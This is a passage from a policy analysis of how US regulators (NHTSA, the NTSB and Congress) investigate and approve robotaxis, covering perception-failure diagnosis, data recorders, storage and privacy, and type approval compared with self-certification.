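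On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner's only evidence was three links to videos. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the agency opened a file on 9 October, although it had no reports of crashes. By law, it must grant or deny a petition within 120 days of its filing. The videos may show that a car was speeding, but they can't show whether it failed to detect the sign, had the wrong school hours in its map, or detected the sign but didn't slow down.

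NHTSA acted even faster on the Cybercab, a Tesla robotaxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The agency opened an audit query on 3 September 2026, the day Tesla put the first few into commercial service in Austin. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency is examining the technical data behind Tesla's declaration that the car meets federal safety standards, and whether Tesla decided that some of those standards didn't apply. The query could show that Tesla certified the car wrongly, but it is unlikely to reveal how well the car detects pedestrians.

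NHTSA also uses audit queries to check crash reporting. It opened one in 2025 because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

### What NHTSA asks for

Once NHTSA has opened an investigation, it can require a company to answer questions and hand over documents. The daily fines for failing to respond are the same as for a missing crash report. In its December 2025 letter to Waymo about school buses, NHTSA gave the company almost seven weeks to answer. For each incident, it wanted:

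- the software version, in enough detail to identify individual updates
- all video from at least 30 seconds before the violation until at least 30 seconds after it
- video of anything remote staff did
- a rendering that shows the video next to the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other road users
- a short explanation of why the car acted as it did

If the video and rendering didn't fully explain the car's behaviour, Waymo had to add views of the output of its perception and planning software.

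This request is demanding and would probably be enough for many planning errors, but it is weaker for perception failures because Waymo makes the rendering. If the network detected a child with 30% confidence and the system discarded the detection as too uncertain, a rendering that shows only accepted objects would have an empty space where the child stood. It would look the same if the network had detected nothing, although the two failures have different remedies.

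NHTSA did not explicitly ask Waymo for raw lidar or radar data or for a chance to replay the incidents. It could probably demand the stored data, because its definition of a "document" includes electronic recordings and databases. It is less clear whether it could make a company run its software while investigators watched.

After a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, NHTSA asked more directly about perception, requesting documents on how the cars detect and classify children and groups of children. It also asked where the remote staff were and how long the delay was in their connection to the car. Waymo appears to have blacked out every answer in the public copy of its reply.

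### The NTSB's investigations

The NTSB looks for a probable cause, so it doesn't have to show that a vehicle is legally defective. It can subpoena records and witnesses and ask a federal court to enforce its subpoenas. It can also make the organisations involved "parties" to an investigation, so their experts can help establish the facts. Waymo and the Austin school district are both parties to the school-bus investigation.

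Company engineers can explain unfamiliar data formats that investigators might otherwise take months to work out, but investigators then learn about the system largely from the people who built it. The NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash, however, produced a second-by-second record of the changing labels Uber's software gave the pedestrian, which is probably the best public diagnosis of a perception failure so far.

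The NTSB can't order a recall or a software change. The Department of Transportation must answer the board's recommendations within 90 days, but companies can ignore them. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, called the school-bus investigation an opportunity to give the board "transparent insights".

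The board is also slow. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. If Waymo releases new software every six weeks, it will have released about nine to 17 new versions by then. The findings could still help other companies, but they would come too late to protect children from the version under investigation.

### Staff and delays

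Burnett, in *NHTSA to shed over 25% of workforce under new Trump rules*, reported that NHTSA's staff was falling from 772 to 555 in 2025, a 28% cut, because of financial incentives to leave. Accounts differ on how many specialists left. Representative Frank Pallone cited reports that NHTSA had lost up to 35% of its expert staff. The agency told Carrier Management (2025) that "significantly fewer" had gone and that it was expanding its Office of Autonomous Safety. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said his department had cut no safety-critical employees, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025). But Senator Maria Cantwell, quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee, said NHTSA's automation office was at one point down to four people.

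These figures don't show how many people at NHTSA can analyse a sensor log in late 2026, which matters more here than the total. In 2026, GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, still found gaps in workforce planning across the Department of Transportation. It again recommended that the department adopt a comprehensive plan for automated vehicles.

NHTSA was already slow before the cuts. Its internal targets are 120 days for a preliminary evaluation and under a year for an engineering analysis. Motor1 reported that government auditors found NHTSA had missed these targets in 33 of 35 investigations sampled from 2018 to 2021. More recently, the school-bus evaluation stayed open for 385 days. NHTSA took about 17 months to move its inquiry into Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis. It made that change in March 2026, Newsday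 reported.

Companies cause some of the delay. In August 2026, NHTSA gave Tesla six more weeks to answer part of one question in an engineering analysis, because Tesla said it needed the time to find the information. Despite the cuts, the agency opened new investigations of Waymo, Avride and Tesla during 2026.

The NTSB is smaller still. According to its *FY2027 Budget Submission* (2026), the President's request would fund the equivalent of 445 full-time staff, who also cover aviation, rail, shipping and pipeline accidents.

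### What a diagnosis requires

Suppose a robotaxi hits a pedestrian in a grey coat at dusk, and the company's rendering shows an empty road where she stood. An investigator would start with the raw sensor data from before and after the impact. If the lidar returned a cluster of points at her position, at least one sensor had registered her and the failure came later in the processing. The system's detections and tracks, including the ones it discarded, would show whether the network missed her, mislabelled her or lost track of her.

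The investigator also needs the map the car was using, because a mistake in it can affect how the car treats an object, as with the Phoenix utility pole. If the car sent remote staff a request for help, the messages would show whether a person gave it wrong information, as happened in Austin in January 2026. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how self-driving companies use these staff.

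These records can narrow down the cause of a failure, and engineers can test possible causes by replaying the sensor data through the exact software version that was driving. They first check that the replay produces the same detections as during the incident. If it doesn't, the replay is missing something, such as a delay caused by an overloaded processor, and isn't reliable evidence. Once the detections match, engineers can change one thing at a time. For example, if correcting the map makes the missing pedestrian appear in the system's description of the scene, the map contributed to the failure. They can then run the company's proposed fix on the same data.

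### What the recorders must store

A conventional event data recorder stores details such as speed, braking, seat-belt use and airbag deployment. NHTSA adopted a rule in December 2024 to lengthen the pre-crash recording from five seconds to 20. The extra time helps explain what a human driver did, but these recorders don't record the car's surroundings.

The United Nations has drafted rules for a recorder designed for self-driving cars, called the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary from a site that follows vehicle rules, describes two kinds of record. The first is a timestamped list of events, such as the automated driving system (ADS) switching on or the car leaving its operational design domain. The second is a continuous record of the car's motion and sensor information around a trigger such as a collision. GlobalAutoRegs'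 *ADS* (2026) describes an amendment that requires images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after.

The table compares these recorders with NHTSA's school-bus request to Waymo:

| Needed for diagnosis | Event data recorder | DSSAD | NHTSA's request to Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | No | 14 seconds of images, with some other sensor information | Video only, from at least 30 seconds before |
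| Detections and tracks | No | Subject of a European proposal on "detected objects" | Predicted paths, and other perception views if needed |
| Software version | No | An earlier UN rule, on automated lane keeping, requires it | Yes |
| Map in use | No | Not listed | Not explicitly |
| Messages to and from remote staff | No | Not listed | Video of their involvement and times of requests |
| Replay on the same version | No | Not listed | Results of Waymo's own simulations only |

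GlobalAutoRegs lists the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom as sponsors of the "detected objects" proposal. For perception failures, a list of detected objects is the most useful addition, because images alone can show that a pedestrian was visible but not whether the system reported her.

TRL's *Preparing for UN ADS regulation*, from a British transport research company, argues that the recorder will help regulators establish what happened and how the ADS responded. That is probably right for many crashes, but a 14-second window would have helped more in some of the cases so far than in others. In Tempe, the radar first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, so the window would have covered the whole approach. In San Francisco, the Cruise car came to rest 8.8 seconds after its first contact with the pedestrian, so a window centred on that contact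 would have ended too early. In Austin, no Waymo car hit anything, so a recorder triggered by collisions would have saved nothing.

The number of readings a recorder takes per second also matters. In mid-2026, governments and manufacturers still disagreed about what the rate should be for conventional recorders, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Uber's software changed its prediction of Herzberg's path between 2.6 and 2.5 seconds before impact. A recorder that took two readings a second could easily have missed a change like that.

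The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, Regulation 185, to governments on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. The United States isn't party to that agreement. It belongs to a second one, for which the UN has drafted a parallel text with the same rule on images. NHTSA would have to put that text through its own rulemaking before it applied to American cars.

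### How much to keep, and for how long

Suppose a robotaxi's sensors produce one gigabyte a second. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week at an average of 15 mph would produce 960 million gigabytes a week, which is far too much to keep. But if the company saved one minute around each of 4,000 hard-braking events, it would keep only 240,000 gigabytes a week. Keeping each clip for six months would mean storing about 6.2 million gigabytes at a time. At two cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, that would cost about $125,000 a month, which a large company could easily afford.

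California's 2012 law on self-driving cars is a precedent for requiring companies to keep data for a fixed period after a triggering event. It required them to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision and keep it for three years.

Participants in the UN talks disagree over which events should trigger recording. OICA and CLEPA, which represent vehicle makers and parts suppliers, object to using sudden deceleration as a trigger in heavy vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) summarises their argument that this trigger is too sensitive for a recorder that must hold several months of data. They would rely mainly on detected collisions. Their concern is reasonable for a truck with little onboard memory, but weaker for a robotaxi fleet that can upload its data, since the UN guidance allows storage outside the vehicle. A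 collision trigger would also leave out most near misses and most braking for phantom objects.

Hard braking isn't enough either, since a car may not brake for something it never detected. An outside report can help only if it arrives before the company deletes the data. When Austin's school district sent Waymo its list of violations in November 2025, some were three months old.

A company could therefore keep a much smaller log of every trip, with the detected objects, the planned path and one heavily compressed video. At one megabyte a second, three months of logs from the same fleet would take up about 12.5 million gigabytes and cost about $250,000 a month to store. The log wouldn't support a full replay, but an investigator could check whether the system had detected a school bus that appears in the video.

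### Privacy

Robotaxi cameras record pedestrians' faces, number plates and some front gardens, and the trip records show where passengers went. A three-month archive would contain footage of millions of people who had nothing to do with a crash, and police or lawyers in unrelated cases might demand access to it. These are good reasons to delete records of routine trips on a fixed date and to limit who can search them before then.

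Blurring faces would protect people in any video that NHTSA publishes. Investigators still need the original video to replay it through the network, because changing the pixels can change what the network detects. The company could keep the original encrypted and release it only for a named investigation. The UN guidance also combines regulator access with limits on access, though for less sensitive data. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, regulators must be able to retrieve the recorder's data through a connection that follows a public standard, while access to some timestamps is subject to data protection rules.

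### Trade secrets and supervised access

Commercial secrecy limits what the public sees much more than what NHTSA sees. The agency's rules require a company that claims confidentiality to submit the complete document, a redacted version for the public, and reasons for the claim. NHTSA may therefore have detailed answers about how Waymo's cars detect children, although the public copy appears to contain none.

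NHTSA could publish the findings most relevant to safety without releasing the documents. The NTSB's timeline of the Tempe crash included Uber's labels and predicted paths without any source code. A similar timeline for Santa Monica could show how far away the child was when first detected and how long the car took to brake. Cruise blacked out most such details in its consultant's report.

Investigators could examine the most sensitive material, such as raw detections, in a secure review room and take away only their findings. American courts already use this arrangement in patent disputes, where the other side's experts read source code on a computer with no internet connection and can print only a limited number of pages. Tesla, which argued that even its crash narratives would help competitors, would probably object. But government investigators have a duty of confidentiality, so the risk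 is much smaller than with publication.

A supervised replay would go further. The company's engineers would run the stored event on their own equipment while investigators chose what to change. The company would not have to hand over its software, and its engineers would partly make up for NHTSA's shortage of specialists, although investigators would still need enough expertise to choose the right changes.

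They would also have to trust that the company was running the same software as the car. A company could prove this by sending NHTSA a digital fingerprint of each release before putting it on the road. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the software, and it reveals nothing about how the software works. If an engineer later changed even one line, the software's code would no longer match the one NHTSA had on file.

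## Does approval before deployment catch more than self-certification?

Investigators can replay a sensor log only after something has gone wrong on the road, but an authority could also examine a self-driving car before it carries passengers. Europe, Japan and China already do this for ordinary cars through type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle type before the maker can sell it. The United States relies on self-certification, in which the maker declares that its vehicle meets federal standards and NHTSA tests a sample of vehicles already on sale.

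### What an American maker certifies

A manufacturer certifies only that its car meets the federal standards, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes were written with human drivers in mind. The standards limit a car's stopping distance, for example, but leave the decision to brake to the driver.

In June 2026, NHTSA proposed to adapt the brake standard to cars without a brake pedal. The law firm Covington (2026) quotes the agency as saying that the standard doesn't cover whether the brakes are "actuated appropriately given a specific driving scenario". A robotaxi could therefore meet the standard even if its perception system failed to detect pedestrians. NHTSA can treat such a failure as a defect and press for a recall, but it usually learns of the defect from cars already in service.

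One group of cars does get a federal review before deployment. If a car breaks a standard because it has no manual controls, its maker needs an exemption before charging for rides. NHTSA has to publish the application, take comments and find that the exemption is in the public interest. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes a June 2025 change that lets the agency attach an "operational authorization" to the exemption, limiting the cars to what the ADS can currently do. The agency can loosen or tighten those limits later. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) reports that NHTSA granted the first exemption for commercial robotaxis of this kind in 2026.

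A robotaxi may need federal permission if it has no steering wheel, but not if it has one that nobody uses, even though both may run the same software. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, but Tesla avoided the review by certifying that the car meets the standards. NHTSA is now auditing that claim.

### The planned competency standard

NHTSA has been considering a standard for driving ability for years. In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), it asked the public how it should oversee the safety of these systems. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, replied that it was too soon to decide on new standards, while the NTSB asked for minimum performance standards.

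NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (January 2025) proposed a voluntary scheme instead. The agency withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. According to Covington, industry comments suggested that few companies would join, and safety groups argued that a voluntary scheme was too weak.

By then, NHTSA had started work on a mandatory standard, which it announced on 10 March 2026 as "Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Performance Assessment" (reference number 2127-AM99). According to the entry in the Office of Management and Budget's list of planned rules, NHTSA expects to identify "behavioral competencies" and to develop objective, practicable and repeatable tests for each one. The agency also wants measures that predict how safe a car will be in each competency, and others that track how safe it turns out to be. If the predictions and the results were both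 public, outsiders could check whether the tests were any good.

The Department of Transportation included this standard in its national strategy for automated vehicles, published on 3 September 2026, but the strategy isn't binding. The department's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, promises "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency". According to Fischer, the first step, an advance notice asking for comments, was still in development then. NHTSA had scheduled it for October. After that notice, the agency must still publish a proposal, take comments again and issue a final rule.

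Jonathan Morrison, who runs NHTSA, wants to finish the competency standard before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking originally gave large manufacturers about five years to comply. With the same notice, a competency standard issued in January 2029 would take effect in 2034. The wait could be shorter for robotaxis, since their owners can change the software without redesigning the car.

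Federal law requires the standard to be objective, which Morrison takes to mean that a manufacturer "can know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. This rules out surprises but still allows useful tests. For example, NHTSA could park a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arm out, and require the car to stop and wait until the arm folds away. Roadworks and flooded lanes would be almost as easy to stage.

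Waymo says the school-bus defect came from the August 2025 release. If so, a single test before sale would still have missed it, because a car could have passed the test in July and begun driving past school buses a few weeks later. The standard would have to apply to each release that could change the relevant behaviour.

### The SELF DRIVE Act

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would ban the sale of an automated driving system unless its manufacturer had written a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to turn this requirement into a federal standard covering each version of the software.

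The safety case would describe the sensors, the operational design domain, the hazard analysis and the criteria the company used to judge its own test results. It would also have to explain how the car meets a list of competencies, two of which directly concern perception. One is detecting and responding appropriately to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. The other is doing the same for objects and events that matter for driving, including emergency vehicles and school buses.

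A safety case could be very useful to an investigator. If the company had claimed, with evidence, that its cars detect 99.99% of school buses with active signals, NHTSA could compare that claim with what happened in Austin. But the bill doesn't set a figure, so the company chooses its own. *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, points out that words such as "appropriately" and "sufficient" are not objective. It expects trouble if NHTSA rejects a safety case because the agency and the company disagree about what those words mean.

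Michael Brooks, who heads the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, criticized an earlier draft of the bill at a House hearing on 13 January. He called the safety case "a quiz that the manufacturers write themselves, grade themselves", and complained that they would never have to hand it in (Brooks, 2026). The bill introduced on 5 February still requires a company to give NHTSA its safety case only on request. NHTSA could ask for one before any crash, but with its reduced staff it might ask for very few, and a company that expects nobody to read its safety case has less reason to write a good one.

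Brooks also objected that companies would report less than they do now, and on crashes he is right. For ADS vehicles, the bill would replace NHTSA's standing order with a national repository that takes reports only of crashes in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vulnerable road user was hit. Waymo's 16 collisions with gates and chains injured nobody, so the repository would have received reports only of any that deployed an airbag or required a tow. Companies would also have at least ten days from learning of a crash to report it, compared with five now for serious ones.

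In return, the repository would collect mileage every quarter, which the standing order doesn't. Outsiders could then calculate a national crash rate for each company, although the bill doesn't ask for miles by software version and the requirement would end after five years. For perception failures, this looks like a poor exchange, because engineers can learn what to test next from an account of a car driving into a chain, whereas a crash rate helps show whether a fleet is safe overall.

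The bill doesn't require reports of near misses or unplanned stoppages either. Brooks prefers the AV Safety Data Act on this point because it would collect data on some incidents that don't involve a crash.

### State law and the bill's prospects

A state could not ban the sale or introduction of an ADS that had a safety case, nor require its own reports of crashes the repository covers. Brooks warned in January that the draft would take away state powers over traffic law, insurance and registration. The February text partly addresses this by protecting all three by name, and it preserves common-law liability. The effect on California's deployment permits is less clear. Sidley thinks states might keep the power to revoke a licence for cars already in use, which would matter in a case like California's November decision to bar Waymo from its freeways.

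Representative Bob Latta, the Republican who introduced the bill, called its structure the "most nimble and narrowly targeted" option, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Hillary Cain of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation argued that self-driving cars will reduce crashes and that national standards are the best way to get them on the road quickly. A company that must satisfy dozens of states may spend its effort on paperwork that adds little safety. Supporters can also point out that federal law requires no safety case today, so even one that the company only keeps on file would be an addition. That argument is weaker because the bill also takes powers away from the states.

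A House panel approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February. Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had written the draft with Latta, withdrew her support and voted against it. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), a broader vehicle-safety bill from May, listed neither the safety case nor the repository in its table of contents. At the end of June, Covington still described the SELF DRIVE Act as a separate, pending bill.

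The bill is unlikely to pass in this form after the November elections. Like the AV Safety Data Act, it lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, and Democrats will then control the House. Aued (2026) reports in *Thursday's Headlines Take On the Status Quo* that Rick Larsen, who is due to chair the House transportation committee, still supports the Republicans' highway funding bill. But that bill's automation rules cover commercial vehicles such as trucks, and it doesn't require NHTSA to write similar rules for robotaxis. A new robotaxi bill would probably have to meet the Democrats' demands for more data, since those were one of their main reasons for voting no.

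### Approval in other countries

The United States has voted for stricter rules at the United Nations than it has at home. On 24 June 2026, it joined China, Japan and European countries in adopting a global technical regulation for ADS. According to NHTSA, the draft included requirements for a safety case, the manufacturer's safety management system, its testing methods and monitoring after deployment. But the vote doesn't change American law, and the national strategy aims to persuade other countries to recognise self-certification. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) asked for requirements that companies can verify for themselves.

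On the same day, the UN adopted a parallel regulation for countries that use type approval. The table compares it with three national or regional systems.

| | Legal state | Who tests | Perception tests | Reports afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation | Adopted in June 2026; cannot take effect before the end of January 2027 | Approval authority or its test organisation, besides the maker | Detection and response, in scenarios that suit the car's domain | Safety-related events, and regular reports |
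| European Union | Rules for fully automated vehicles in force since 2022, at first for small series | Approval authority or its test organisation, besides the maker | Track and road tests with other road users and obstacles | Serious safety events within about a month, and regular reports |
| United Kingdom | Act passed in 2024; government planned the full scheme for the second half of 2027 | Government authorises each vehicle type | None named in the Act | Set by regulations and the terms of each authorisation |
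| China | Mandatory ADS standard in preparation; pilot approvals since December 2025 | Test organisations and the industry ministry | Track and road tests in pilots | Crashes and safety incidents |

The UN and EU systems combine four kinds of evidence. Assessors audit how the company manages safety, including how it checks its simulators. They then watch or run tests on a track, ride in the car on public roads, and receive reports once the cars are in service. If a company passes the track test by preparing for it, the audit may still reveal poor engineering, and in-service reports may reveal a fault that both missed.

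An older UN regulation includes a direct test of perception, which no American standard for ADS has. Since 2021, it has covered automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature for motorways. The maker declares how far ahead the system can detect other road users, and for the original 60 km/h version that distance had to be at least 46 metres. Testers then place dummies of a pedestrian and a motorcycle in the lane and at the outer edges of the neighbouring lanes, and check that the system detects them. But the test is small, and the Honda's trouble with reflective strips shows that detecting a pedestrian in one outfit proves little about detecting one in another.

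The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but leaves the tests to later rules. The Act is stronger on what happens after approval. It provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find out how to prevent them, without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does. Companies commit a crime if they withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information, and the penalties are heavier if someone is killed or seriously injured as a result.

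The British offence covers conduct like Cruise's omission of the dragging from its first report. American law could punish it too, and in 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The British duty goes further by also covering what a company tells the government to get its cars approved.

China used to rely mainly on local permits for robotaxis. In December 2025, its industry ministry approved two Level 3 models for limited use on certain roads in Beijing and Chongqing. It has also drafted a mandatory safety standard for Level 2 driver assistance, planned to take effect in 2027. If the final version includes track tests at night and around roadworks, it would cover hazards similar to those in Dongchedi's highway tests.

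### Passing the test and failing on the road

Approval before sale has failed badly for car exhaust emissions. Both Europe and the United States require an authority to approve a car's emissions before sale, and Volkswagen's diesel cars passed. About 11 million cars worldwide had software that recognised the official laboratory test and reduced emissions only during that test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

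The same thing can happen to a perception test without any cheating, since engineers can tune a network to a known dummy and honestly believe that it detects people equally well. After the scandal, European law changed to require authorities to test some cars already on the market. The same spot checks would be valuable for robotaxis, particularly after a software update.

Software updates complicate type approval in general. A UN regulation requires manufacturers to track which software affects an approved feature, and a change that affects the feature may need a new or extended approval. Manufacturers can usually tell whether a change affects conventional brakes. But a developer who retrains a neural network on more pictures of roadworks can't be sure how that has changed its detection of cyclists. If the authority reviews every update, it may delay the repair of a dangerous fault by months,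 while if the company decides which updates need review, the authority might never see a release like Waymo's in August 2025.

### UL 4600 and who pays the assessor

A country without type approval can still have outsiders check a safety case. Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a voluntary American standard from 2020. It sets out what a safety case for a self-driving car should cover and requires an independent assessment. The assessor asks, for example, how the developer knows that its training data include enough wheelchair users, and whether the evidence supports the answer. Under the standard, the developer should also keep checking the safety case against what happens on the road.

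UL 4600 doesn't set a pass mark for detecting pedestrians or require the assessor to drive the car. A good assessor can notice that the developer never considered chains across driveways. If the developer did consider them and reports 3,000 successful tests with a thick white chain, the assessor has to notice that the tests didn't include grey ropes. This gap is much harder to find by reading documents than by testing the car on a track at night.

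The developer normally chooses and pays the assessor, so an assessor who fails too many clients may lose them to a rival. European type approval has a similar weakness, because the maker usually pays the test organisation and can choose which country to apply in.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in Gujarat, India, that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. The effect might be smaller for robotaxis, because their safety is harder to measure than pollution from a chimney. But safety cases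 often depend on judgement, which gives an assessor even more room to please the client.

### Has approval found failures earlier?

No authority appears to have shown that its approval process finds perception failures earlier than self-certification does. To show this, an authority would have to publish the faults it found before deployment, which companies usually treat as confidential. Few failures on European roads would be weak evidence that approval works better, because driverless cars have covered far fewer miles there than in the United States.

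Finding faults after deployment has worked to some extent in the United States. NHTSA says its follow-up of crash reports between June 2025 and July 2026 contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. In every case, the cars were already on public roads when the agency acted.

California offers a limited comparison, since it requires a state permit before deployment. Cruise had one when its car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Waymo had one when seven of its cars drove between cones into Bay Area roadworks in May 2026, a month after its cars had entered closed freeways in Arizona, which has no equivalent review. California's permit requirement didn't prevent either of the failures there. But the state bases its permits largely on documents and on what companies certify about their own testing, so these cases are weak evidence of what an authority that runs its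 own perception tests would catch.

Comparing countries by their recalls would take several years, even if the fleets were alike. Suppose two countries have the same traffic and mileage, and in one year ten serious faults reach the road under self-certification and five under approval. If the two systems were equally good, a gap at least that large in favour of approval would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. One year of data is therefore too little, and over several years the cars and the rules would both change.

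A quicker comparison would use software that has already failed. Waymo could give an assessor the release with the school-bus defect, the one that drove into closed freeways and the one that hit chains, mixed with the corrected versions. The assessor would run the UN's tests, or NHTSA's when they exist, without knowing which releases were faulty. If all the faulty releases passed, the approval process would not have caught these failures. The corrected versions are needed because an assessor who rejected everything would also catch every fault. The assessor would have to choose the tests without looking at the recall reports, because the reports describe the situations in which the software failed.

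The same approach can estimate how many faults remain in a new release. Suppose the developer finds 40 faults before deployment, and an outside laboratory that hasn't seen the developer's list finds 20. If 16 of those 20 are already on the list, the developer has found about 80% of the faults that the laboratory can find. If that share holds for all faults, there are about 50 in total. Together, the two have found 44, so about six remain. The laboratory found four faults that the developer missed, and an authority could compare the cost of finding them with the harm they would have done on the road.

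The estimate is too low if the laboratory and the developer have trouble finding the same faults, which is likely when the laboratory borrows the developer's simulator or tests the same list of scenarios. The size of the error would become clearer in the cars' first months in service. If the estimate was six undiscovered faults and 15 appeared on the road, the laboratory would need to test conditions that the developer had not.
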